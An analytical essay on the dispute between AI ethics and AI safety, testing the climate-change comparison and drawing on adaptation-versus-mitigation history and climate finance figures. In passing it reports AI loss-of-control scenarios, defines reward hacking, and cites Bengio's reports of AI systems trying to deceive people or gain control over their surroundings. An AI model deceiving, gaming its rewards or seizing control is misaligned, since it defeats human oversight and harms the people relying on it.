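# Present-Day AI Harms and Future AI Catastrophe: The Climate Comparison and Whether Concern for One Requires Concern for the Other

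## The two concerns and how they came to be set against each other

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to worry about either present-day harms or catastrophic risk. *Present-day harms* are the damage that AI systems already do to people through discrimination, wrongful accusation or misinformation. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes death or loss of freedom on the scale of whole societies or more. The gravest part of it is *existential risk*, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

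Brauner and Chan (2023) give an example of each concern in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration relied on AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large sums back. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty. In the catastrophe Brauner and Chan fear, companies build systems that outdo people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology. Competition pushes organisations to replace expensive staff with these systems and to skimp on testing, until the systems run much of a society's production, management and military. If the systems then pursue goals at odds with human ones, people could end up marginalised or extinct. This loss of control is a forecast, whereas the Dutch case has victims whom officials can count. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) consider disagreement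 about how likely the loss of control is to be one root of the dispute between the two concerns.

Research on present-day harms is usually called AI ethics, and research on loss of control is usually called AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Researchers in AI ethics tend to see a discriminatory system as the product of an unequal society. The paper traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their worry into engineering tasks such as preventing "reward hacking", where a system earns its score without doing what its makers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good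 with the resources available, strongly influenced AI safety.

The two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. But they sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both communities, so the division is less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score nearly all of 3,555 papers for how far each engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Much of this disengagement probably comes from differences in topic, since a paper on biased hiring software has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, so the open hostility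 must appear mostly outside the research literature, in newspapers, open letters and social media.

### The quarrel of 2023

The complaint predates the publicity. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, trace it to at least 2016, when the AI scholar Kate Crawford called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her remark is an early form of the *distraction claim*, the view that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present-day harms.

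The debate over the two concerns reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and whether they should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs. Its footnotes cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.

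Those four objected to being associated with the letter. In a reply published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they said that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way, and listed exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They had a point about the workers and the data, but they overstated the case on synthetic media, because the signatories had asked for watermarks to tell real material from artificial. The four had proposed this themselves in 2021 and said they still supported it. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out the letter's sensible demands, and they blamed longtermism, a family of views in moral philosophy that give great weight to people in the far future. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign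 citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, warned publicly of its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise science fiction presented as science and attend to today's problems. Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its one sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, although the sentence doesn't mention climate change. In a short preamble the organisers acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that the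 gravest ones were hard to raise in public.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, perhaps the most careful of the critical replies. They reasoned that most signatories must believe runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, because otherwise the signatories would be demanding that the data centres close at once. They concluded that risks of similar weight that are already here should come first, and that extreme risks belonged in the conversation but "should not dominate it".

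The editors of the journal *Nature* went further in late June, in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote a rebuttal, *Nature and the Machines*. Both had a stake in the matter, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. They objected that the editors had assumed, absurdly in their view, that nobody can worry about two things at once, and had ignored how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency doctors run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they send home very few who are dying. The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and Price and Connelly argued that the editors could not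 have had evidence that an AI catastrophe was improbable enough.

The objection that one person can worry about two things at once seems the weaker one, because critics such as DAIR's four authors were complaining about the limited space in newspapers, budgets and parliaments. The argument from the consequences of error counts against the word "stop", but it leaves open how much attention the improbable disaster should get.

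By August, Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the one-sentence statement, were defending it in TIME. They argued that the two problems have common roots and that societies can tackle both, as they do with climate change. A year later, the mathematician Olle Häggström looked back on the exchange in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores also show that confrontational papers are more common in AI ethics. This does not settle who is at fault, because people who believe they are losing attention have more cause to complain, and whether they are losing any has to be measured.

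### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone examined these terms three years before the letters and found people using them for four different things: how capable the AI system has to be, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Some writers define the two terms on different scales. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

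This confusion has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's case that AI poses an existential risk by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's case never depended on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and can achieve anything.

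One of their examples shows that the same harm can be near-term on some scales and long-term on others. Suppose software of the kind already used for welfare, hiring and credit keeps disadvantaging the same groups, and the resulting inequality becomes irreversible. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a larger version, in which bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies together lock in far more extreme global inequality. Such a process needs no new technology and may already have begun. It could also affect whole societies for generations, but nobody knows whether it will.

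| | Dutch fraud accusations | Inequality that present systems make permanent | Loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Systems in use | Systems in use | Much more capable systems |
| When the effects fall | Already | From now on, for generations | Within a decade on some forecasts, much later on others |
| Certainty | Documented | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Extremity | Tens of thousands of families | Whole societies | Everyone |

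Neither label fits the middle column, and "long-term" has become an awkward label for the last one. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by mid-2024 many estimates were under ten years. He proposes dropping "long-term" for an event that many leading experts think may happen this decade. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" can suggest that people who care about discrimination are short-sighted, even though discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while "long-term" lets its users congratulate themselves on their foresight. They also object to "ethics" and "safety", since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and a biased policing system is a safety matter for the people it targets. "Present-day harm" and "catastrophic risk" are somewhat better. Both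 can apply to the same process, because the first means that damage has happened and the second refers to how large it could be.

### What "not competing priorities" can mean

People who want to end the quarrel often say that the two concerns are not competing priorities. They may mean any of five things by it.

- The *climate comparison*: present AI harms are no more a reason to ignore future AI risks than present climate damage is a reason to ignore future warming. Brauner and Chan use it when they say that climate change obliges people to deal with air pollution and current disasters while preventing worse weather later.
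- The *common-cause claim*: present-day harms and feared catastrophes arise from the same defects in AI systems or in the institutions that build them. Brauner and Chan name two such defects. Nobody knows how to design systems that reliably behave as intended, and companies under competitive pressure, with little accountability, release them anyway.
- The *pathway claim*: present-day harms themselves make a catastrophe more likely. Price and Connelly suggest that if algorithms designed to addict people to their devices are feeding a mental health crisis, every other threat becomes harder to deal with.
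- The *commitment claim*: a person who cares about one of the two would be inconsistent not to care about the other. Lazar and colleagues come near it when they ask why anyone should trust people to handle future AI risks who will not do the hard work on present ones, though their question is more about competence than consistency.
- The *denial of the distraction claim*: attention to catastrophic risk does not take attention, money or law-making away from present-day harms. Häggström explains how this could be so. If the supply of attention is fixed, one field's gain is the other's loss, but alarm about one may also enlarge the supply for both.

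These five claims are easy to confuse, and an example in which all of them fail may help to distinguish them. A tenant's roof leaks, and people say the foundations of the house will give way in twenty years. A storm damaged the roof and old mine workings lie under the foundations, so the problems have separate causes. The rainwater runs off into the street and doesn't harm the foundations. The tenant is moving out in spring and only wants a dry bed until then, so she can consistently care about the roof and not the foundations. She can pay for only one tradesman, so if she hires a surveyor, she can't hire a roofer. Surveyors have measured sinking in the house next door, so a leak there would be no excuse for ignoring the foundations, but in her house the sinking is only a rumor.

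Changing one fact at a time separates the claims. If the same careless builder built both the roof and the foundations badly, the common-cause claim is true and the rest remain false. If instead a broken gutter sends the rain under the house, only the pathway claim is true. If the tenant means to grow old there, she cannot consistently care about a dry bed but not about whether the house stands, whatever caused the trouble and however little money she has. If talk of the foundations alarms the landlord into paying for the roof as well, that talk has not drawn resources away from the roof, even if it is baseless. If a surveyor measures the same sinking here as next door, the comparison between the houses is sound, though the tenant still leaves in spring and can still pay for only one tradesman.

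So evidence for one claim does not automatically support another. Brauner and Chan make this mistake, or come close to it, when they reject the distraction claim "because both problems share a common core". A shared cause does not create more newspaper space or research funding. It helps only to the extent that one remedy serves both concerns, so their case rests on the remedies they propose: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for the study of social impacts. They concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

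## The comparison with climate change as an argument

The climate comparison has several versions, which compare different things. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered an imagined critic's objection that emphasising existential risk takes attention away from current harms and from the marginalised people who speak about them. Bengio agreed that the point was important but denied that addressing current harms and existential risk was "an either/or choice". He asked whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts.

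Brauner and Chan answered the same complaint in TIME that August, and also used the climate to make a point about timescales. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human abilities broadly within five to twenty years. They wrote that twenty years is short, and that people regularly consider effects on that scale when discussing the climate. They then compared AI's present and future harms to air pollution and disasters now and more extreme weather later.

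By 2024 people were asking Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risk because it "would suck all the air out of the room". Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that this would be an odd request in climate politics. Hardly anyone tells campaigners to keep quiet about mitigation (cutting the emissions that cause warming) for fear of harming the discussion of adaptation (reducing the damage from warming). This version of the comparison is about whether to discuss catastrophic risk at all, and it pairs two remedies, whereas the earlier versions paired two harms.

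The fullest treatment of the comparison is Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post written soon after the pause letter of March 2023. The post lists heat waves, drought and rising seas as effects of the same greenhouse gases, and points out that nobody founds a separate organisation to fight each of them. It recommends the same "big tent" approach for AI.

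The choice of example matters more than these writers acknowledge. Droughts and rising seas result from warming, whereas air pollution merely comes from many of the same chimneys as carbon dioxide. A filter can remove the soot while the carbon dioxide escapes. So in Brauner and Chan's example, a remedy for a present-day harm may do nothing for the later one. That is probably closer to the situation in AI than the droughts are, but it gives less reason to hope that work on present-day harms and work on future catastrophe will turn out to be the same.

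More recent writers have used the comparison differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defends the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk, by noting that climate summits likewise put global warming before habitat loss and air pollution, because international meetings deal with global problems. The Ethics Centre compares government efforts on the two dangers, contrasting forty years of climate institutions and hundreds of billions of dollars with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. In *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (September 2026), the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins called AI the bigger priority but added that both deserve serious attention.

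The same month, the climate researcher Leah Stokes complained that AI was taking up everyone's attention. In *Has AI Overtaken Climate Change in Threatening Humanity with Extinction?*, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran in Arabic, Harlan reports Stokes's argument that climate change, unlike AI, is not a hypothetical threat because it is already killing people, for example in that summer's heat waves in Europe. Her complaint was a version of the distraction claim, directed at AI itself, and came three years after Bengio had used the climate comparison to argue that the two AI concerns need not compete.

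### The argument in steps

Bengio's question about droughts compresses an argument that has five steps when written out.

1. Climate change already does damage, such as droughts.
2. That damage is no reason to ignore the damage climate change will do later, such as flooding from higher seas.
3. So "this does harm now" is not enough to justify "we may ignore the harm it could do later".
4. Some people argue that because AI does harm now, we may ignore the catastrophe it could cause later.
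5. So their argument fails, unless they can add another reason.

Logicians call this refutation by analogy. Suppose somebody argues that most burglars drink coffee, so a man drinking coffee is probably a burglar. The quickest reply is that most bishops drink coffee too, so by the same reasoning he is probably a bishop. The reply works even though bishops and burglars have little in common, because the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion about bishops. Likewise, to defeat Bengio's argument, a critic would have to find a difference between AI and the climate that makes the inference hold for AI but not for the climate. Listing other differences between them isn't enough.

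The comparison with climate change is not evidence that an AI catastrophe could happen. Shark attacks this summer are no reason to ignore sea serpents next summer, but people can still ignore sea serpents because they do not exist. The comparison applies equally well to real and imaginary dangers, so it cannot help anyone tell which kind AI catastrophe is.

The argument also doesn't determine how to divide effort. A coastal town short of water could accept all five steps and still spend nine-tenths of its budget on water tanks and a tenth on the sea wall, or the reverse. Climate policy doesn't supply a ready-made answer either, since the benchmark models described in *Power Couple?* (2026) treat adaptation and mitigation as substitutes.

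The headline of *Nature*'s editorial against doomsday talk comes very close to the fourth step. So does a later piece by five bioethicists, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, in which Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) write that the remedy "is not to direct our gaze to the distant future" but to work with the people AI has left behind. So Bengio did not invent the position he argues against. But the *Nature* editors also called the doomsday stories fearmongering, which is a second reason to object to them, and the climate comparison does not address it.

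Other critics, such as Lazar and colleagues, make the milder argument that present risks should come first. They add that a reckless or malicious person using AI is far more likely to do, at an earlier stage, whatever a rogue AI could do. Someone can hold this view about which risks to address first and still agree with Bengio's climate comparison.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, breaks down what speakers say into chains of reasoning and counts them. Five speakers argued that known threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens outweigh existential risk from AI because those threats are more credible or nearly certain. Two argued that general intelligence needs major breakthroughs and may be centuries away, so people today can hardly influence the outcome and later generations will be better placed to act. Their argument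 mentions present harms only at the end, as a better use of people's time. The numbers are tiny, but neither argument relies on present harms alone. Brauner and Chan's version of the climate comparison could persuade the two speakers in the second group if they came to believe that general intelligence is twenty years away rather than several centuries.

### How far the two cases match

Some people hope the comparison will not only refute an objection but also give warnings about AI some of the credibility of climate science. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), for instance, says that denial of man-made warming dangerously delayed government action, and urges people to call out denial of AI risk in the same way. It uses the word "deniers" only for those who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use, so the term doesn't cover most of the critics discussed here. Unlike a refutation,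 this use of the comparison requires the two cases to match part by part.

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Greenhouse gases | In dispute: growing capability, unreliable design, hurried release |
| Present damage | Heat waves, droughts, wildfires | Wrongful accusation, discrimination, deepfakes |
| Future damage | More extreme weather, higher seas | More of the same, and possibly loss of control |
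| Evidence linking present and future | Measured physics and tested models | Arguments, early experiments, polls of experts |
| Remedy at the source | Cutting emissions | Limiting or changing what AI systems can do |
| Remedy for the effects | Sea walls, drought-resistant crops | Defences, safeguards and habits that limit the damage |

Second Thoughts sees the closest match in the first row. In both cases, according to the post, a wide range of effects comes through "a single channel". For the climate, the channel is the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and for AI it is increased capability, which drives targeted misinformation and job loss and could let AI escape human control.

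Treating AI capability as the counterpart of greenhouse gas works fairly well for misinformation, since better systems make more convincing fakes, but not for the Dutch fraud accusations. The tax administration put too much trust in risk profiles that were crude by today's standards. A more capable system might have accused fewer innocent families, whereas adding carbon dioxide to the air never makes the planet cooler. Brauner and Chan blame unreliable design and hurried release instead of capability, so even supporters of the comparison disagree about what corresponds to greenhouse gas.

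Scientists can't measure AI risk the way they measure carbon dioxide. Second Thoughts concedes that warming is objectively measurable, whereas AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, are not. This was a little too pessimistic about capabilities, since Bengio's 2024 essay includes a chart of test scores in which many systems pass the human level. But a mathematics score doesn't show how many people a system will wrongly accuse or whether it will obey its operators, which is what matters here.

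The two also differ in the kind of damage they do. This year's heat wave is a sample of the longer, hotter ones to come, whereas a false accusation of fraud is not a small sample of humanity losing control of its future. Second Thoughts accepts this difference for the worst case. Most AI harms grow gradually with capability, as climate damage grows with each tenth of a degree, but there may be a threshold at which AI escapes human control, and nobody knows where it lies. *AI Risk Skepticism* likens climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which machine ability would rise slowly enough for people to react, and warns that AI's actual development may leave less room for error.

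In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, the blogger Isabel Dahlgren draws a closer parallel with tipping points, the temperatures beyond which warming sets off irreversible changes. She likens them to the point at which AI systems start improving themselves. The two are similar, but the comparison helps only if people have reason to believe that both thresholds exist.

I would not, however, put too much weight on the difference in kind. 

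Bengio's first example, drought and rising seas, also pairs different kinds of damage. A drought alone would not show that seas will rise. People connect the two because a single theory, tested against a great many measurements, explains both. AI has no theory of that quality connecting biased software to loss of control. Some present evidence is more closely related to the feared catastrophe. Bengio reports early signs that AI systems try to deceive people or gain more control over their surroundings in pursuit of a harmless goal. That evidence would be directly relevant to loss of control even if no algorithm had ever discriminated against anyone.

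Bengio acknowledges that nobody has a quantitative model of future AI like those researchers use to sample future climates, so the only numbers available are people's subjective probabilities. He trusts expert polls about as much as economists' long-range forecasts, and he doesn't think they should be the only basis for policy.

His own attempt at a calculation, in the FAQ of 2023, illustrates the difficulty. He asks readers for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (A); that someone will then instruct it to do something catastrophic (B); that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intend (C); and that existing defences will hold even so (D). The risk is then roughly

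A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

The middle term is the chance that B or C or both occur. With invented figures of 50% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 80% for D, the result is 4.4%. The arithmetic is correct, but all four inputs are opinions, so a reader with more faith in the defences might put D at 98% and get 0.44%, a tenth as much.

Climate modellers also disagree with one another, but they can run a model over past decades and compare its output with recorded temperatures. They can also estimate what policies achieve. Harlan notes that earlier projections included possible warming of 4°C, whereas scientists now expect 2.6°C on current policies and trends. Nobody can yet estimate how much a given law has lowered the risk from AI.

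The remedies match better, though not in the way Bengio's 2024 version suggests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) compares climate mitigation with changing what AI systems can do, and climate adaptation with adjusting society so that those systems' effects do less damage. The idea of adapting to present harms and mitigating future ones fits climate change tolerably but AI rather badly, because either remedy can address either kind of harm. For example, an engineer who retrains a biased hiring system is mitigating a present harm, while a health service that prepares for AI-designed pathogens is adapting to one that may never come.

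### People who doubt only the later harm

The most serious objection to the comparison is that it does not address the doubts of the people it is supposed to persuade. Many people accept that AI does damage now but doubt that it will ever cause a catastrophe, while hardly anyone takes the equivalent view of climate change. These people do not believe that present harm excuses everyone from thinking about future harm, or they would be as relaxed about the sea level in 2100 as they are about superintelligence. They doubt the AI catastrophe because they find the case for it weak, and the comparison with climate change does not strengthen that case.

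Many critics fit this description. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that rests on dubious assumptions about intelligence and evolution and would run into many physical limits. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) distrusts the forecasters because, he says, most of their predictions have been wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) shows concern for the future when it complains that talk of superintelligence pushes aside long-term problems such as the environmental damage from AI's energy use.

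Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* is an even clearer case of accepting Bengio's point that future harms count while rejecting warnings of extinction by AI. It argues that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and cites a 2019 report which warned that a pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments did not prepare. Yet Normal Tech considers the warnings of extinction by AI sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety.

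Survey evidence supports part of the objection. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports on University of Zurich experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who worried much more about present AI risks than about future catastrophes. But a person may think a catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about her job. The objection's claim about the climate is an impression rather than a survey result, though there is good reason to expect it to be right. Anyone who blames a drought on climate change has to accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which is most of the case for higher seas, whereas a person can blame a false accusation on a biased algorithm without believing anything about superintelligence.

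Stokes can dismiss future AI catastrophe as hypothetical and campaign against future climate damage without contradicting herself, because she treats present climate damage as evidence about future climate damage and sees no comparable link between present and future harms in AI. Comparing AI with climate change cannot establish that link.

The best defense of Bengio is that he was attacking an argument people do use, whatever else they believe. If the editors of *Nature* have a better reason for silence than the existence of present risks, they should give that reason first. If critics have to argue that catastrophe is too unlikely, instead of that AI is already hurting people, the two sides at least disagree about something that evidence can bear on. Bengio accepts this, and writes that he would understand the worry about adding noise to public debate if the people who want him to keep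 quiet had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible.

Bengio asks critics to prove too much. By Price and Connelly's standard, they only have to show that a catastrophe is improbable enough for its size. But he is right, in the FAQ, to separate "unlikely" from "uncertain". Calling a scenario speculative doesn't show that it is improbable, and when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to find out more.

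Defenders can also point to the history of climate science. Second Thoughts recalls that people began to recognise warming as a potentially serious problem as far back as the 1950s, and that solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times what they cost when the post appeared. The people who started work then were right to do so, even though they lacked today's evidence and remedies. AI may now be where climate change was in the 1950s. But people remember this warning because it came true. Some biologists forecast worldwide famines for the 1970s with at least as much conviction, and the famines did not arrive on that scale. The early case for warming also had physical evidence behind it, since physicists in the 1950s could already measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Anyone who appeals to this history therefore needs evidence about AI that shows the case for AI catastrophe resembles the early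 case for warming more than the case for the famines.

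## What climate policy shows about present and future priorities

Bengio observed that hardly anyone asks climate campaigners to stop talking about mitigation for the sake of adaptation. He was right, but in the 1990s many campaigners wanted other people to stop talking about adaptation, because they feared that governments would lose interest in preventing warming once they heard they could cope with it. This reversed the distraction claim, since people concerned with the future were objecting to plans to protect people already suffering from storms and droughts.

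Adaptation can also protect people in the future, as when a town builds a sea wall against the seas of 2080. But most help for people harmed by climate change today comes from adaptation, so its history is a fair test of whether concern for present harms and concern for future ones are as compatible as the climate comparison implies.

### The taboo on adaptation

*Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, described how adaptation fell out of favour. It was an important option in the early policy discussions of the 1980s, but for much of the next two decades advocates of emission cuts regarded it roughly as American religious conservatives regard sex education, as a compromise that would only encourage the dangerous behaviour. In 1992, the year before he became US vice-president, Al Gore called adaptation a "kind of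 laziness".

The fear had some basis. A country that cuts its emissions pays now for a benefit that arrives decades later and is spread over the whole world, whereas it keeps nearly all the benefit of building a sea wall. Governments will therefore be tempted to build walls and go on burning coal, and if they all do so, the sea will eventually rise above the walls.

In *Misdefining ‘climate change’*, Pielke (2005) argued that the UN climate convention of 1992 also created a bias against adaptation, because it defines climate change as only the change people cause by altering the atmosphere. Storm drains protect a city from heavy rain whatever its cause, but under this definition they are climate policy only to the extent that greenhouse gases made the rain heavier.

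By 2007 he and his co-authors thought the taboo had become untenable. Even rapid cuts in emissions would take decades to affect the climate, and poor countries were demanding help with the damage in the meantime. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of cities on low coasts. In the Philippines, policymakers had begun to worry about seas rising by one to three millimetres a year while overlooking the pumping of groundwater, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Critics of AI doomsday talk make a similar complaint, that worry about a future catastrophe leads people to overlook harms happening now.

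Gore later changed his mind. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him telling *The Economist* that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention". Others remained wary, and in 2008 a writer for Grist warned of an "adaptation trap", the belief that adapting is easier and cheaper than fighting climate change, or that it can achieve anything meaningful without an intense, immediate effort to cut emissions. That same spring, Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, criticized what he called the insidious assumption that support for adaptation must mean less support for mitigation. Both could be right, because the Grist writer was discussing what adaptation can achieve, while Pielke was discussing how talk of adaptation affects voters.

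The statements of advocates and the wording of the convention are good evidence that the taboo existed, but it is harder to establish how much damage it did. Nobody has counted the sea walls that went unbuilt because of it, and poor countries would have been short of money for them anyway.

### Does learning about adaptation weaken support for mitigation?

Psychologists have tested the fear behind the taboo, which is that news about adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions. Under the *risk compensation* hypothesis it should, because people who hear of a remedy relax and take more risks. Under the *risk salience* hypothesis, the news should raise support by reminding people of the damage.

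*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, participants read a news article about an irrigation technology. One group read that it improved efficiency, another that it reduced emissions, and a third that it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates in the other two groups, and were keener on subsidising the technology. The second experiment, about reducing the demand for air conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce this result, which may well have been due to chance because it had appeared in only one political group. Neither experiment produced evidence that reading about adaptation lowered support for mitigation.

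Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found a more encouraging result in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*. They asked some participants to think about adapting to climate change in their own area before asking what they would do to reduce emissions. These participants were significantly more willing than a control group, who skipped the adaptation questions, to take steps such as flying less.

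The cost of adaptation might affect support for mitigation more than the idea of adaptation does. In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) therefore told people in a sample of 2,000 Americans about the costs of adaptation and asked about their support for mitigation. Such information could make climate change look manageable, or make people want to avoid the expense. In an article about the experiment for The Conversation, the researchers advised readers not to be afraid to talk about the costs of dealing with climate change.

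So the fear of the 1990s has little support among ordinary members of the public. The one finding in its favour concerns a different remedy. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air can reduce support for mitigation policies. Perhaps people relax if they think a remedy will undo the cause of a problem, but not if they think it will only limit the damage.

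These experiments are also limited because they measure what people say a few minutes after reading something, while Gore was worried about what governments would do over decades. A minister who already dislikes emission cuts needs only an alternative her voters will accept, and adaptation may be one. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) reports that American Republicans favour adaptation over mitigation. That preference could bring new supporters to climate policy or give politicians a respectable way to avoid mitigation, and surveys cannot determine which.

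### How the money divides

In 2024, about thirty times as much climate investment went to mitigation as to adaptation alone. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, a report for the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tracked just over $2 trillion of investment that year. They classed $1,907 billion as mitigation, $64 billion as adaptation and $36 billion as serving both.

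The unmet need for adaptation is also large. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* summarises the 2026 *Adaptation Gap Report* of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035, or $420 billion after inflation. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public money. Governments called in 2025 for this finance to triple by 2035, but that would provide only $85–120 billion a year, or 20–29% of the $420 billion. Even with developing countries' own public spending added, more than half the need would remain unmet.

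Mitigation has crowded out adaptation only if adaptation would have received more money had mitigation received less. The thirty-to-one ratio of mitigation to adaptation spending isn't enough to establish this, mainly because the two kinds of money come from different people.

| | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked worldwide, 2024 | $1,907 billion | $64 billion |
| Private share | 65% | 6% |
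| Typical private spending | Electric cars, heat pumps, solar panels | Desalination plants |
| Largest source | Private investors and households at home | Public money from abroad |

Households alone spent $332 billion on mitigation, five times the world's total tracked spending on adaptation. Someone who buys an electric car because it is cheap to run would not otherwise have spent the money on a flood barrier in Bangladesh.

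Public donors, who could move money between mitigation and adaptation, divide it much more evenly. According to Down To Earth, developed countries' climate finance for developing ones in 2024 included $86.9 billion for mitigation and another $15.1 billion for projects that serve both purposes. Mitigation's share was nearly two-thirds, which leaves roughly a quarter for adaptation alone. If mitigation is crowding out adaptation anywhere, it is probably here. Donors also have a selfish reason to prefer mitigation. According to FERDI's *Climate finance for adaptation*, mitigation has a global objective while adaptation deals with local damage. A donor such as Germany therefore benefits from avoided carbon dioxide emissions in India but gains little from a drainage system in Dhaka.

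The figures are unreliable. Abraham and colleagues explain that public funders usually count the whole cost of a mitigation project but only the relevant part of an adaptation project. A desalination plant counts as adaptation if climate change has made water scarce, but not if the town has grown, so somebody has to judge each case. Storm-proofing and cooling often go unrecorded because the people who pay for them think of them as maintenance. These problems make adaptation spending look smaller than it is, while generous labelling makes it look larger. UNEP's report examined 111 investments by 13 funds and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15 of them, while 21 had no direct adaptation focus.

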